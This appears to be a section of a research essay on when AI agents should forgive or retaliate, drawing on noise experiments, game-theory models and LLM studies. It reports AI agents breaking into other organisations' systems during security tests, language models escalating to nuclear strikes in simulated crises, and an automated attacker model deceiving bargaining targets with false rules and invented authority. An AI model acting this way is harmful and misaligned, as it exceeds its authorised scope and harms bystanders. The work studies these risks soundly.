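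An agent can also be generous in smaller steps. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) gave participants ten coins in each round, each worth twice as much to the other player as to its holder. The other player was really a program. One version gave as many coins as the participant had given in the previous round, and the other gave one more. In the noisy sessions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds.

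Without noise, participants gave the strict program 7.6 coins a round and the generous one 6.8, a difference that could be due to chance. With noise, they gave the strict program between 4.6 and 5.5 coins, depending on whose gifts the noise affected, and the generous one between 6.3 and 6.8. They also thought the strict program was less kind when there was noise, although it followed the same rule.

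Most of the gain from generosity went to the participants. Averaged over all sessions, the generous program earned 7.97 guilders a round and the strict one 7.86, while participants earned about 8.80 with the generous program and 7.72 with the strict one. An owner who cared only about its own earnings would have had a reason to choose the generous program only in the noisy sessions. Van Lange and colleagues also expect generosity to fail when most other players are trying to earn more than their partners, or when errors are so frequent that nobody can recognise a friendly act.

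AI agents usually act for someone else, and people seem to be less forgiving when they act for others. In *Coping with Noise in Social Dilemmas*, 294 students played a similar game against a tit-for-tat program. Some played for themselves, while others believed they were representing a team whose rewards depended on the result. Noise reduced cooperation among the representatives but had no detectable effect on those playing for themselves. The representatives also judged the other player's motives more harshly, and cooperated less after noise had reduced that player's gift. The difference between the groups in the overall effect of noise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, an agent trained on records of human negotiation may not give other agents the benefit of the doubt.

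Discussing what went wrong may help the two sides. *How to cope with "noise" in social dilemmas* (2004) found that communicating about noise reduced its harm to cooperation, although in the second experiment this worked only for people with low trust. The eastern grid agent's decision to ask its neighbour about the strange commands would be an example.

### When an agent acts without authority

In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agent was running on its models.

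OpenAI said that the models had been taking part in cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It had said earlier that the models had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

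Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that the company blamed a "configuration error" that had connected the models to the open internet. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) adds that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner and notified the affected organisations. The intrusions went back to April, and Anthropic said two of the three victims had not noticed them, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (State of AI, 2026).

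If Hugging Face had used an agent that automatically struck back at any apparent attacker, the agent would have had to guess whom to hit, because Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward. It might have hit a bystander. Willison (2026) quotes an executive at Modal, a cloud computing company, as saying that the attacking agent had also used a system that a Modal customer had left open to anyone. If the counterattack had reached OpenAI, it could have destroyed records that investigators needed or started a retaliation spiral.

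Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing the attacker's identity or intentions. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company closed the routes the agent had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. An unintended intrusion can do as much damage as a deliberate one, so it makes sense to take steps like these immediately and decide about retaliation once the facts are clearer.

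Unauthorised acts also differ from the random errors in the experiments. Each of those errors was independent of the last, so a second defection was strong evidence of intent. An agent that has misunderstood what it may do will probably keep doing it. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. If a misdirected agent is as persistent as a hostile one, further hostile acts add no information about intent, and the 68% in the earlier calculation does not change.

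It is also hard to say how common such incidents are. Anthropic found its three after reviewing 141,006 test runs, or about one for every 47,000 runs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). To judge whether an intrusion was a mistake, a victim also needs to know how many intrusions are deliberate. If developers ran a million similar tests a year, they would cause about 21 unintended intrusions at that rate. If criminals also used AI agents for 200 deliberate ones, fewer than 10% of intrusions by AI agents would be unintended. A mistake would be much more likely if the victim could trace the intrusion to a well-known developer with little to gain from it, so identifying the attacker would also help the victim decide how to respond.

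An unintended act may still be the owner's fault. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A threat can persuade owners to be more careful, which weakens the argument that firmness can't prevent mistakes. If better safeguards cost an owner 1 unit and cut the chance of an intrusion from 10% to 2%, a self-interested owner will pay for them as long as it would lose more than 12.5 units from an intrusion. A bill for damages creates the same incentive as a counterattack that causes an equal loss. It also does much less harm if the victim has blamed the wrong party, because the accused can dispute it before paying.

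If victims forgave every unauthorised act, however, deliberate attackers would start claiming that their agents had acted without permission, so victims need evidence that is hard to fake. OpenAI published a technical report and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of the incident. Anthropic reported intrusions that two victims had not noticed, which a deliberate attacker would have had little reason to do. What both companies did afterwards is probably better evidence of their intentions than anything Hugging Face could have learned from the attack itself.

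### Honest disagreements about what is fair

An agent can also look like an exploiter when it is doing what its principal wants and both believe its behavior is fair. Baumann and Yudkowsky describe this problem in theory. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows it happening between trained agents.

One of their games has the payoffs below. In the grid example, the two options could be plans for sharing the line. East's payoff is listed first, and both sides get nothing if they choose different plans.

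| | West chooses plan A | West chooses plan B |
|---|---|---|
| **East chooses plan A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **East chooses plan B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Plan A has the larger total payoff, 5 compared with 4. Plan B is better for the worse-off side, because West gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin between the plans gives East 3 and West 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of the two payoffs. Each choice follows from a different welfare function, a rule for ranking outcomes by how good they are for everyone involved, and all three rules treat the two sides impartially. But if East's developer trains its agent to maximise the total and West's developer trains its agent to help the worse-off side, the agents will choose different plans every time and get nothing.

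Neither agent punishes the other in this game, but punishment does occur in a more complicated one, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They can take some coins only by stepping on them together, and one agent benefits more from these. Each of the other coins is available to only one agent. Always taking coins together gives the largest total, but an agent trained to avoid inequality expects the one that benefits less to take some coins for itself. Stastny and colleagues used a version of tit-for-tat that learns a cooperative strategy and punishes departures from it. This version treated some of its opponent's attempts to follow a different impartial rule as defections and retaliated.

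In both games, agents trained separately on the same welfare function did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair, and agents trained on different welfare functions did much worse. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. An agent that performs well in the Prisoner's Dilemma could therefore still start needless conflicts when it has to bargain.

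Stastny and colleagues reduced the problem by giving an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its opponent's behaviour fits a welfare function other than the one the agent is using, the agent picks again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as real defection. This substantially improved cooperation in both games, even when only one of the agents was flexible. In the game with two plans, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare functions in common.

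But a flexible agent ends up on a rigid opponent's preferred terms. If East will accept either plan and West insists on B, East gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had under plan A. East can protect itself by favouring plan A whenever it picks again. The next table is an illustration and isn't from the paper. In it, East picks plan A with a fixed probability in each round until the two agree, and both then keep to the agreed plan. A flexible West is equally likely to pick either plan.

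| East's chance of picking plan A | East's average payoff per round after agreeing with a flexible West | Average rounds lost against a West that insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 9 |
| 100% | 4.0 | They never agree |

A rigid agent does better against a flexible opponent, so each developer has a reason to make its agent rigid, but two rigid agents with different rules get nothing. East could discourage rigidity with graded refusal, going along with plan B slightly less than three-quarters of the time. A rigid West would then average less than the 1.5 it could have had from a coin toss. East would also get less than 1.5, so this makes sense only if some owners of rigid agents would notice and make their agents more flexible.

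Whether the flexible East is being exploited depends on which arrangement is fair, and the two sides disagree about that. Some demands are easier to judge. Stastny and colleagues compare payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second is worse in total, less equal, and worse for the side that gets less, so they argue that no impartial welfare function would favour it. An agent that accepted only impartial rules could give way in an honest disagreement over plans A and B and still refuse (1, 11).

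An agent can apply this test only if it knows what the other side really gets. The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, which Stastny and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. If the second player claimed the first deal was worth only 0.5 to it, when the true value was 10, (1, 11) would look better for the worse-off side, and a greedy demand would look principled. The eastern agent would need an independent way to check such a claim, such as metering data from the western grid, before it treated the demand as an honest disagreement.

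## Whether restraint invites more exploitation

Restraint reduces the harm from each incident, but it may lead to more of them. The size of any increase is hard to measure, though several experiments show how opponents treat an agent that holds back.

### A restrained model in simulated nuclear crises

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention.

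The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's cities. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne also gave each one a number. Returning to pre-crisis positions was 0, a full conventional assault was 80, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a lead of five points ended the game.

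Payne also added accidents. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model chose, and only that model was told it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

In nine games, the only time limit was a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

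| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini, so "restraint" in these games still included a good deal of conventional fighting. GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced, and its opponents learned to rely on that. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that GPT-5.2 undermined its own threats by repeatedly de-escalating. GPT-5.2 recognised in its reasoning that its opponent was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but it kept holding back. It lost all four games despite having the stronger nuclear forces, as the deterrence model predicts.

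With a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action rose to 200, and it went at least as far as a limited nuclear strike in every game. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it would lose everything unless it escalated, so it launched a limited strike and won.

GPT-5.2's opponents had not expected it to escalate. In a 12-turn game, Claude was nearly four points ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. The danger in these games came from GPT-5.2's change of policy as much as from its earlier restraint.

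### What firmness achieved

The same games also give little support to the idea that threats restrain opponents. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, including threats. They de-escalated even less often after actions at or above the level of a limited strike (Payne gives figures of both 18% and 14%). The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and 27% of these led the other side to de-escalate. Claude followed through on its threats more reliably than GPT-5.2, but its threats worked only slightly more often, 29% of the time compared with 27%.

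No model made even a symbolic concession, and when models de-escalated, they only fought less hard. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all choices.

These percentages may understate how effective threats are, because they leave out attacks that an opponent never considered making. They would also be more informative if compared with the rate at which opponents backed down after milder actions. But they suggest that a firm agent facing one of these models should have expected to carry out many of its threats.

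In the games between copies, both sides had the same policy. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Each found the other's threats highly credible, which seems to have made them escalate faster. Two copies of Gemini reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without either going beyond 125, and one side slowly lost about half a point of territory.

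In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to a limited nuclear strike or beyond. The only exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which both sides held back. So when GPT-5.2 held back against Claude or Gemini, it lost the territory without preventing nuclear escalation.

Payne's rules also decided the winner by territory, so a win after nuclear strikes on both countries counted as much as a peaceful one. A simple example, which isn't from the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, equally matched sides each win half the time, and an escalating side always beats a restrained one. If either side escalates, there is a nuclear exchange that lowers each side's payoff by c. The table gives the payoff to the side whose policy is in the left column.

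| | Other side is restrained | Other side escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained** | 0.5 | −c |
| **Escalates** | 1 − c | 0.5 − c |

If c is less than 0.5, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an opponent gains by exploiting restraint. If c is more than 0.5, an opponent facing a restrained agent does better by being restrained too. The harm from a real nuclear war would far exceed half the value of winning a territorial dispute, so a leader who considered that harm would have no reason to exploit a restrained rival in this way. Payne's rules gave the models no points for avoiding that harm, which corresponds to c = 0.

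That is only partly reassuring. In the right-hand column, escalating is still better for any value of c, because holding back doesn't prevent the war. A real exploiter might also ignore the damage, for example because its developer trained it on a measure of success that doesn't include damage.

### How far to trust the crisis games

Twenty-one games is a very small sample. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against rivals, there would be about a 3% chance of all six being in games with a deadline. That suggests deadlines mattered, but the two groups of games also differed in other ways, such as the opponents. Three of the four games without a deadline were against Claude, and five of the eight with one were against Gemini.

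The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. Without a deadline, the leaders dealt with nervous allies or a shift in the balance of power. The games with deadlines included a rival preparing a first strike and a rival trying to overthrow the government, and in the second of these the leader's instructions were to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines' effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios.

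The design also made restraint look worse than it often would be. The gentler side lost ground every turn under the rules. Leaders also read in their instructions that backing down would lose them allies or invite challenges around the world, which may help explain why no model conceded anything. The eastern grid agent, by contrast, can block some strange commands and wait until morning without giving its neighbour part of the grid.

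A model may also choose differently when it faces the same situation again. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. On prompts about escalation, the choices ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. A model's five answers all matched on only 43% of these prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a milder option in others. GPT-5.2 was about average, at 47% and 21%.

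One game for each pairing and scenario is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to pressure. But the two studies measure different things. Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions, so their results can't show whether a model would exploit an opponent that had been patient for 20 turns.

In some versions of their benchmark's escalation prompts, they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised GPT-5.2's share of nuclear choices by 4.2 percentage points, a much smaller change than Payne saw, which suggests that alarming language alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 started winning in Payne's study. The deadline itself, or the losses that had built up by then, may have mattered more.

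The format of a model's role description can matter just as much. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told GPT-5.2 that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, then had it play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave the same description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. In another model, the same change shifted it by 1 point.

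Payne gave his leaders detailed biographies, so GPT-5.2's restraint may have depended partly on how he wrote them. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. His results are good evidence that a language model can detect an opponent's restraint and exploit it, but they don't reliably indicate how often this would happen with current agents or in a dispute with different rules.

### Repeated games between language models

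Simpler games allow many more trials. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, by Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), reports on repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. According to Payne's summary, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was catastrophic when most other players were hostile. Claude was more flexible.

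Cooperative strategies did much better in later tournaments, because most of them were conditional. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write complete strategies for the game, which were then turned into computer programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. One style described the game openly, another disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the same payoffs as above (5, 3, 1 and 0).

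The next table shows what aggressive and cooperative strategies from the same model earned per round against each other in games without errors. Two cooperative strategies playing each other usually earned close to 3 each.

| Model | Game described openly: aggressive, cooperative | Game disguised: aggressive, cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89, 1.89 | 1.92, 1.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24, 1.24 | 1.80, 0.99 |
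| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40, 2.40 | 1.97, 1.70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.08, 1.07 | 2.40, 2.39 |

When the game was presented openly, the models' cooperative strategies gave an aggressor almost no advantage. An aggressor also earned less than it would have by cooperating, so it had no reason to stay aggressive. When the game was disguised, three of the four models wrote cooperative strategies that let an aggressor come out ahead. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies earned slightly less than the 1 point per round that constant defection guarantees. A model can evidently write a strategy that resists exploitation in a textbook game and still write a softer one for what looks like ordinary business, which is the situation agents will mostly face.

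Zúñiga Bolívar then had twelve agents, each using a strategy with one of the three attitudes, play each other. Agents that scored well tended to replace those that scored badly until only one attitude was left. When there were four agents of each kind at the start, the aggressive ones took over in 13% of runs, averaged across all the models and prompts, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the figure rose to 29%.

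The results were worse when eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive. Aggressive agents took over in 42% of runs without errors and about 65% of runs with errors, close to the 67% expected by chance. Errors therefore removed almost all of the advantage of cooperating in these runs. Generous tit-for-tat likewise needs enough partners that reward cooperation.

Earlier cooperative models were also open to exploitation. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) created *Welfare Diplomacy*, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players have to balance military conquest against spending on their own people's welfare. Agents built on the best language models of the time achieved high welfare overall, but other players could exploit them. Unlike Payne's game, *Welfare Diplomacy* rewarded the models for what they gained from peace.

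### People and cooperative machines

An AI agent's opponent may also be a person. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play simple economic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people, but they cooperated less with the AI agents than with people and exploited them more.

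The participants' expectations matter because a player can defect out of fear or greed. A player who expects the other side to defect may defect only for protection, and would be reassured if the other side had a reputation for restraint. But people who expected cooperation and defected anyway were taking advantage of it, and the same reputation would encourage them to exploit more. The AI agents had no later round to respond in, so these results apply best to brief dealings with strangers. When an agent can withdraw its cooperation later, people have a selfish reason to treat it fairly.

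### Learning agents that can extort each other

The results so far come from agents with largely settled habits. If both sides are still learning, a weakness that one agent can exploit may eventually lead both to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 100 rounds per match. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. It had to infer which kind of opponent it faced from that opponent's moves.

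These agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the random opponents, or told the agents who they were playing, they ended up defecting instead. Weis and colleagues explain the result with three further experiments:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each opponent during a match and switch to the most profitable response.
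2. They froze that agent, so that it could still adapt during a match but no longer learned between matches. They then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while defecting some of the time.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each one's attempts to make the other cooperate had some success, both within matches and over the course of training, so both became more cooperative.

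The second step is an example, in trained networks, of Press and Dyson's mathematical result that an agent can be extorted if it always chooses the best response. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that agents trained against simpler learners arrived at policies very close to Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies.

The third step gives some hope that exploitation can be a stage on the way to cooperation. An extorter needs its victim to cooperate, so it has to offer something in return, which makes it less hostile than an agent that always defects. When both sides extort each other, neither can keep the larger share.

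However, this depends on both sides continuing to learn. Companies usually fix a language model's internal settings before deploying it, although the model can still adapt within a conversation. A deployed model is therefore much closer to the frozen agent in the second step than to the pair in the third. An opponent could learn to extort it over thousands of matches, and it would not learn to push back until its developer updated it. The evidence also comes from very small networks playing a game with two moves, where cooperation is easy to recognise.

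### Opponents that search for weaknesses

An exploiter doesn't need to understand an agent if it can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested this by building an automated attacker for four simple economic games. The attacker was a language model, and nobody told it which tricks to try. Instead, a search program repeatedly rewrote its instructions and kept the versions that earned the most.

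In one of the games, two players bargained over 100 units, and each had costs of 30. An agreement therefore created a surplus of 40, or 20 each if split evenly, and either side could get 0 by refusing. Before the search, the attacker earned between 20 and 22 against each of six target models, about an even split. Afterwards, it earned between 39 and 65. Its average against five of the six was more than the whole surplus, so those targets were accepting deals worse than no deal. GPT-5.2 resisted best, but the attacker still took almost the whole surplus from it.

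The attackers succeeded mainly through deception, including false claims about the rules, invented authority and artificial urgency. A firm agent can fall for these too, so the experiment isn't direct evidence against restraint. It does show how much an agent's apparent strength depends on its opponents, since all six targets looked like competent bargainers until attackers could practise against them. An opponent may discover an agent's rate of forgiveness more easily than a convincing lie, because it only has to defect a few times and count how often the agent forgives it.

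The targets also improved quickly. Wang and colleagues had each target model summarise its worst losses as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. In the bargaining game, all six models then made a profit against the attacker that had beaten them. Their average profits ranged from 1.6 to 9.3, still less than half of an even split. They say early results against newly trained attackers were good in most cases, though some targets needed more rounds of attack and correction.

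### One policy in many copies

These searches take effort, so an exploiter is more likely to bother if it can use the result many times. In Wang and colleagues' bargaining game, the search raised the attacker's earnings by 44.5 units per deal against the weakest target and 18.9 against the strongest. If the search cost 1,000 units, the attacker would need 23 deals with the weakest target to recover that cost, or 53 with the strongest. It would be worth searching for a way to exploit a model that handles 10,000 negotiations a day, but not a person who bargains a few times a year.

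Having many copies also undermines a common form of restraint. An agent that overlooks the first defection, in case it was a mistake, loses very little to any one opponent. But if 1,000 copies of the agent each deal separately with the same opponent, the opponent can defect once against every copy and cooperate from then on. With the usual payoffs, the opponent gains 2,000 points and the copies lose 3,000. No copy retaliates, because each sees only one defection. A limit on losses fails in the same way if each copy has a separate limit.

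The obvious remedy is for the copies to share a record of what their opponents do, but they then need a different rule for when to retaliate. Even an honest partner that makes errors 1% of the time will appear to defect about ten times in 1,000 deals, so copies that retaliated after the second defection in the shared record would end up fighting nearly everyone. They should respond to the rate of defection instead. An opponent that defected once against each copy would stand out immediately. Even one that defected in only 2% of deals would produce about 20 defections in 1,000 deals, and an honest partner would reach that number only about 0.3% of the time.

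With a shared record, a large group of copies can forgive more safely than a single agent, because it can tell a pattern from an accident much sooner. But the copies may work for competing owners who don't want to share information about their business. Sharing a record also means that one false entry, or a partner's fault that affects every deal at once, could turn all 1,000 copies against someone who meant no harm.

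Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that copies of one model will often choose differently in the same situation. This gives an exploiter some reason for caution, as graded refusal does, but nobody has chosen how likely each response is. If each copy of a generally restrained model had an independent 1% chance of retaliating seriously when provoked, an exploiter that provoked 200 copies would have an 87% chance of setting off at least one conflict. By then, it would already have exploited the copies that gave way.

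## How stakes and irreversibility change the balance

Even if restraint brings more exploitation, an agent may do better to put up with it when the alternative is a ruinous conflict. It is tempting to conclude that the higher the stakes, the more an agent should forgive. A simple decision rule, which is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature, shows why that doesn't follow. It uses five quantities:

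- p is the chance that the apparent attack was deliberate.
- E is the loss from further exploitation if the attack was deliberate and the agent doesn't retaliate.
- d is the share of that loss that retaliation would prevent.
- s is the chance that retaliation starts a spiral.
- C is the cost of the spiral to the agent's side.

Retaliation saves pdE on average and costs sC, so restraint is better when

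pdE < sC

Suppose p is 0.5, d is 0.6, s is 0.05 and C is 1,000. If further exploitation would cause a loss of 10, retaliation prevents an expected loss of 3 but adds an expected loss of 50, so the agent should hold back. If the loss from further exploitation would instead be 1,000, retaliation prevents an expected loss of 300 and still adds 50, so the agent should retaliate.

If everything in the first case were a hundred times larger, E would be 1,000 and C would be 100,000. Retaliation would then prevent 300 in harm on average and cause 5,000, the same ratio as 3 to 50, so the agent should still hold back. High stakes alone therefore don't favour restraint. With these probabilities, restraint is better whenever a spiral would do more than six times as much harm as the exploitation, whether the dispute is over a few dollars or a national power grid.

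The balance also depends on which losses can be repaired. If a court or an insurer would eventually restore 90% of a 1,000-unit loss from exploitation, E falls to 100. Retaliation then prevents a loss of only 30, less than the expected conflict loss, sC, of 50. If instead the owners could rebuild 90% of what a spiral destroyed, C would fall to 100 and sC to 5, and retaliation would be worthwhile even to prevent a loss of 20. The case for restraint is strongest when exploitation leads to financial losses but conflict would kill people.

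### What the rule leaves out

In Jervis's deterrence model, restraint can also lead to conflict, but the rule assumes it never does. If holding back carries a 3% chance of a spiral and retaliating carries a 5% chance, retaliation adds only two percentage points of risk. The expected loss from retaliating then falls from 50 to 20, and retaliation becomes worthwhile once E is above 67 rather than 167.

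The chance of a spiral probably also depends on whether the act was deliberate, because an innocent neighbour is more likely to see retaliation as an unprovoked attack. Stronger evidence of hostility would then make retaliation look safer as well as more useful. Suppose the chance of a spiral, s, is 2% after a deliberate attack and 8% after a mistake. The average is still 5% when p, the probability that the act was deliberate, is 0.5. If evidence raises p to 0.9, the average falls to 2.6%, and retaliation is worthwhile once E is above 48.

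Larger retaliation may prevent more exploitation but is also more likely to escalate, as in the earlier model where each response overshoots. Retaliation may deter other agents too, but the rule counts this only if E includes what they would take. The rule also counts only effects on the agent's own side, although a spiral can harm people who have no part in the dispute.

The hardest quantity to estimate is s, the chance of a spiral. With E at 100, retaliation prevents a loss of 30. It adds an expected loss of 50 if s is 5%, but only 5 if s is 0.5%, and nobody has the data to tell those two apart for AI agents. The rule is therefore more useful for finding out what a decision depends on than for making the decision automatically.

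### Waiting for evidence

An agent can often delay retaliation but can't undo it, so it has a reason to wait when more evidence is coming, even if retaliating now would be better than never retaliating.

The next table shows the agent's average gain compared with never retaliating, using the same probabilities and setting C at 1,000. An agent that waits finds out for certain whether the act was deliberate and retaliates only if it was, but the delay loses either 5% or 20% of what retaliation could have saved.

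| Loss from further exploitation (E) | Retaliate now | Wait, losing 5% | Wait, losing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | 3.5 | −1 |
| 200 | 10 | 32 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 260 | 215 |

Waiting is worth 25 on average to the agent, because it avoids the risk of a spiral in the half of cases where the act was a mistake. The agent should wait as long as it would lose less than that during the delay. In the bottom row, a 20% loss during the delay comes to 60, so the agent should act at once.

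Waiting can also lead to more retaliation. In the top row, an agent that had to decide immediately would not respond to any apparent attack, while one that could investigate easily would respond to the deliberate attacks. Real investigations are less conclusive than this, so the table overstates the benefit.

A fast software opponent can do a lot of damage during a delay of only minutes. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses in interactions between AI systems in safety-critical areas, or make systems return to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses set limits. They mention the temporary halt in trading during the 2010 flash crash. A pause that binds both sides gives people time to investigate without letting the quicker agent gain an advantage.

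### Concessions that can't be taken back

Waiting helps only if the agent can still respond later. Suppose the western grid agent demands permanent administrator access to the eastern controllers and promises to use it only for maintenance. If the eastern agent agrees, the western agent could lock it out the next day. A cap on losses, like the one in Roman and colleagues' work, would not protect the eastern agent then, because it would have no way to stop the losses when they reached the cap.

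A small loss becomes large if it recurs every year without end. If the owner loses 10 units from a concession that lasts one year, E is 10, and in the first example retaliation saved only 3 of those units on average. If the owner loses 10 units every year forever, and values each year 5% less than the one before, E is 200. Retaliation then saves 60 units on average, which is more than the expected loss of 50 from a spiral. This calculation assumes that the western agent never asks for more, although it has a strong incentive to if the eastern agent can't refuse.

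An expiry date can make some concessions of this kind safer. The eastern agent could lend its neighbour extra capacity for a month, or grant access that lapses after a day unless the eastern agent renews it. The expiry has to be enforced by equipment that the neighbour can't control.

A binding promise never to retaliate is another irreversible concession. Hammond and colleagues warn that when an agent commits inflexibly to cooperation, others can adapt and exploit that commitment. An agent that wants to reassure other agents would do better to promise to wait before retaliating, because it could keep that promise and still be able to respond.

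### Last rounds and deadlines

A patient agent expects to recover its losses in later rounds, so a known last round weakens the case for patience. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a tit-for-tat partner that has just defected by mistake, an agent in the final round gets 5 by retaliating and 3 by forgiving. With six or more rounds left, forgiving is always better, because retaliating would start an alternating feud that averages only 2.5 per round.

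An opponent also has less reason to behave well in the last round, since nobody can punish it afterwards. If both players expect defection in the last round, they gain nothing by behaving well in the round before it, and in theory the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. GPT-5.2's escalation in Payne's simulated crises suggested that a deadline can also change behaviour sharply in practice.

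After the last round, however, retaliation can't prevent further exploitation by the same opponent. In the decision rule, d is then zero, and retaliation makes sense only if it deters others who are watching. An agent near a deadline should therefore focus on protecting itself beforehand.

One protection against defection in the last round is to keep the end date uncertain. Another is to have the opponent leave a deposit with a third party, which it loses if it defects. Defecting then gains the opponent 2 points, so a deposit of 3 points is enough to deter it, provided the third party can tell a defection from an accident.

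A shift in power can push the declining side to fight early, because it expects to be unable to resist later. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that German fear of Russia's growing strength was a major cause of the First World War. If Russia could have credibly promised not to use its future strength to expand, Germany would have had less reason to fight early. An AI agent whose rival is improving quickly could face similar pressure, and a patient policy won't remove it unless the rival can make such a promise.

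### Launch on warning

Nuclear strategists have debated for decades whether a country should launch on warning. Under this policy, it fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. The alternative is to absorb the first strike and retaliate with whatever weapons survive.

Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show American officials' reservations about launching missiles on warning of an attack. Around 1960, analysts noted that the air force could recall bombers, but not missiles, after a false alarm. They doubted that a warning system alone could justify an irreversible launch. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough would survive.

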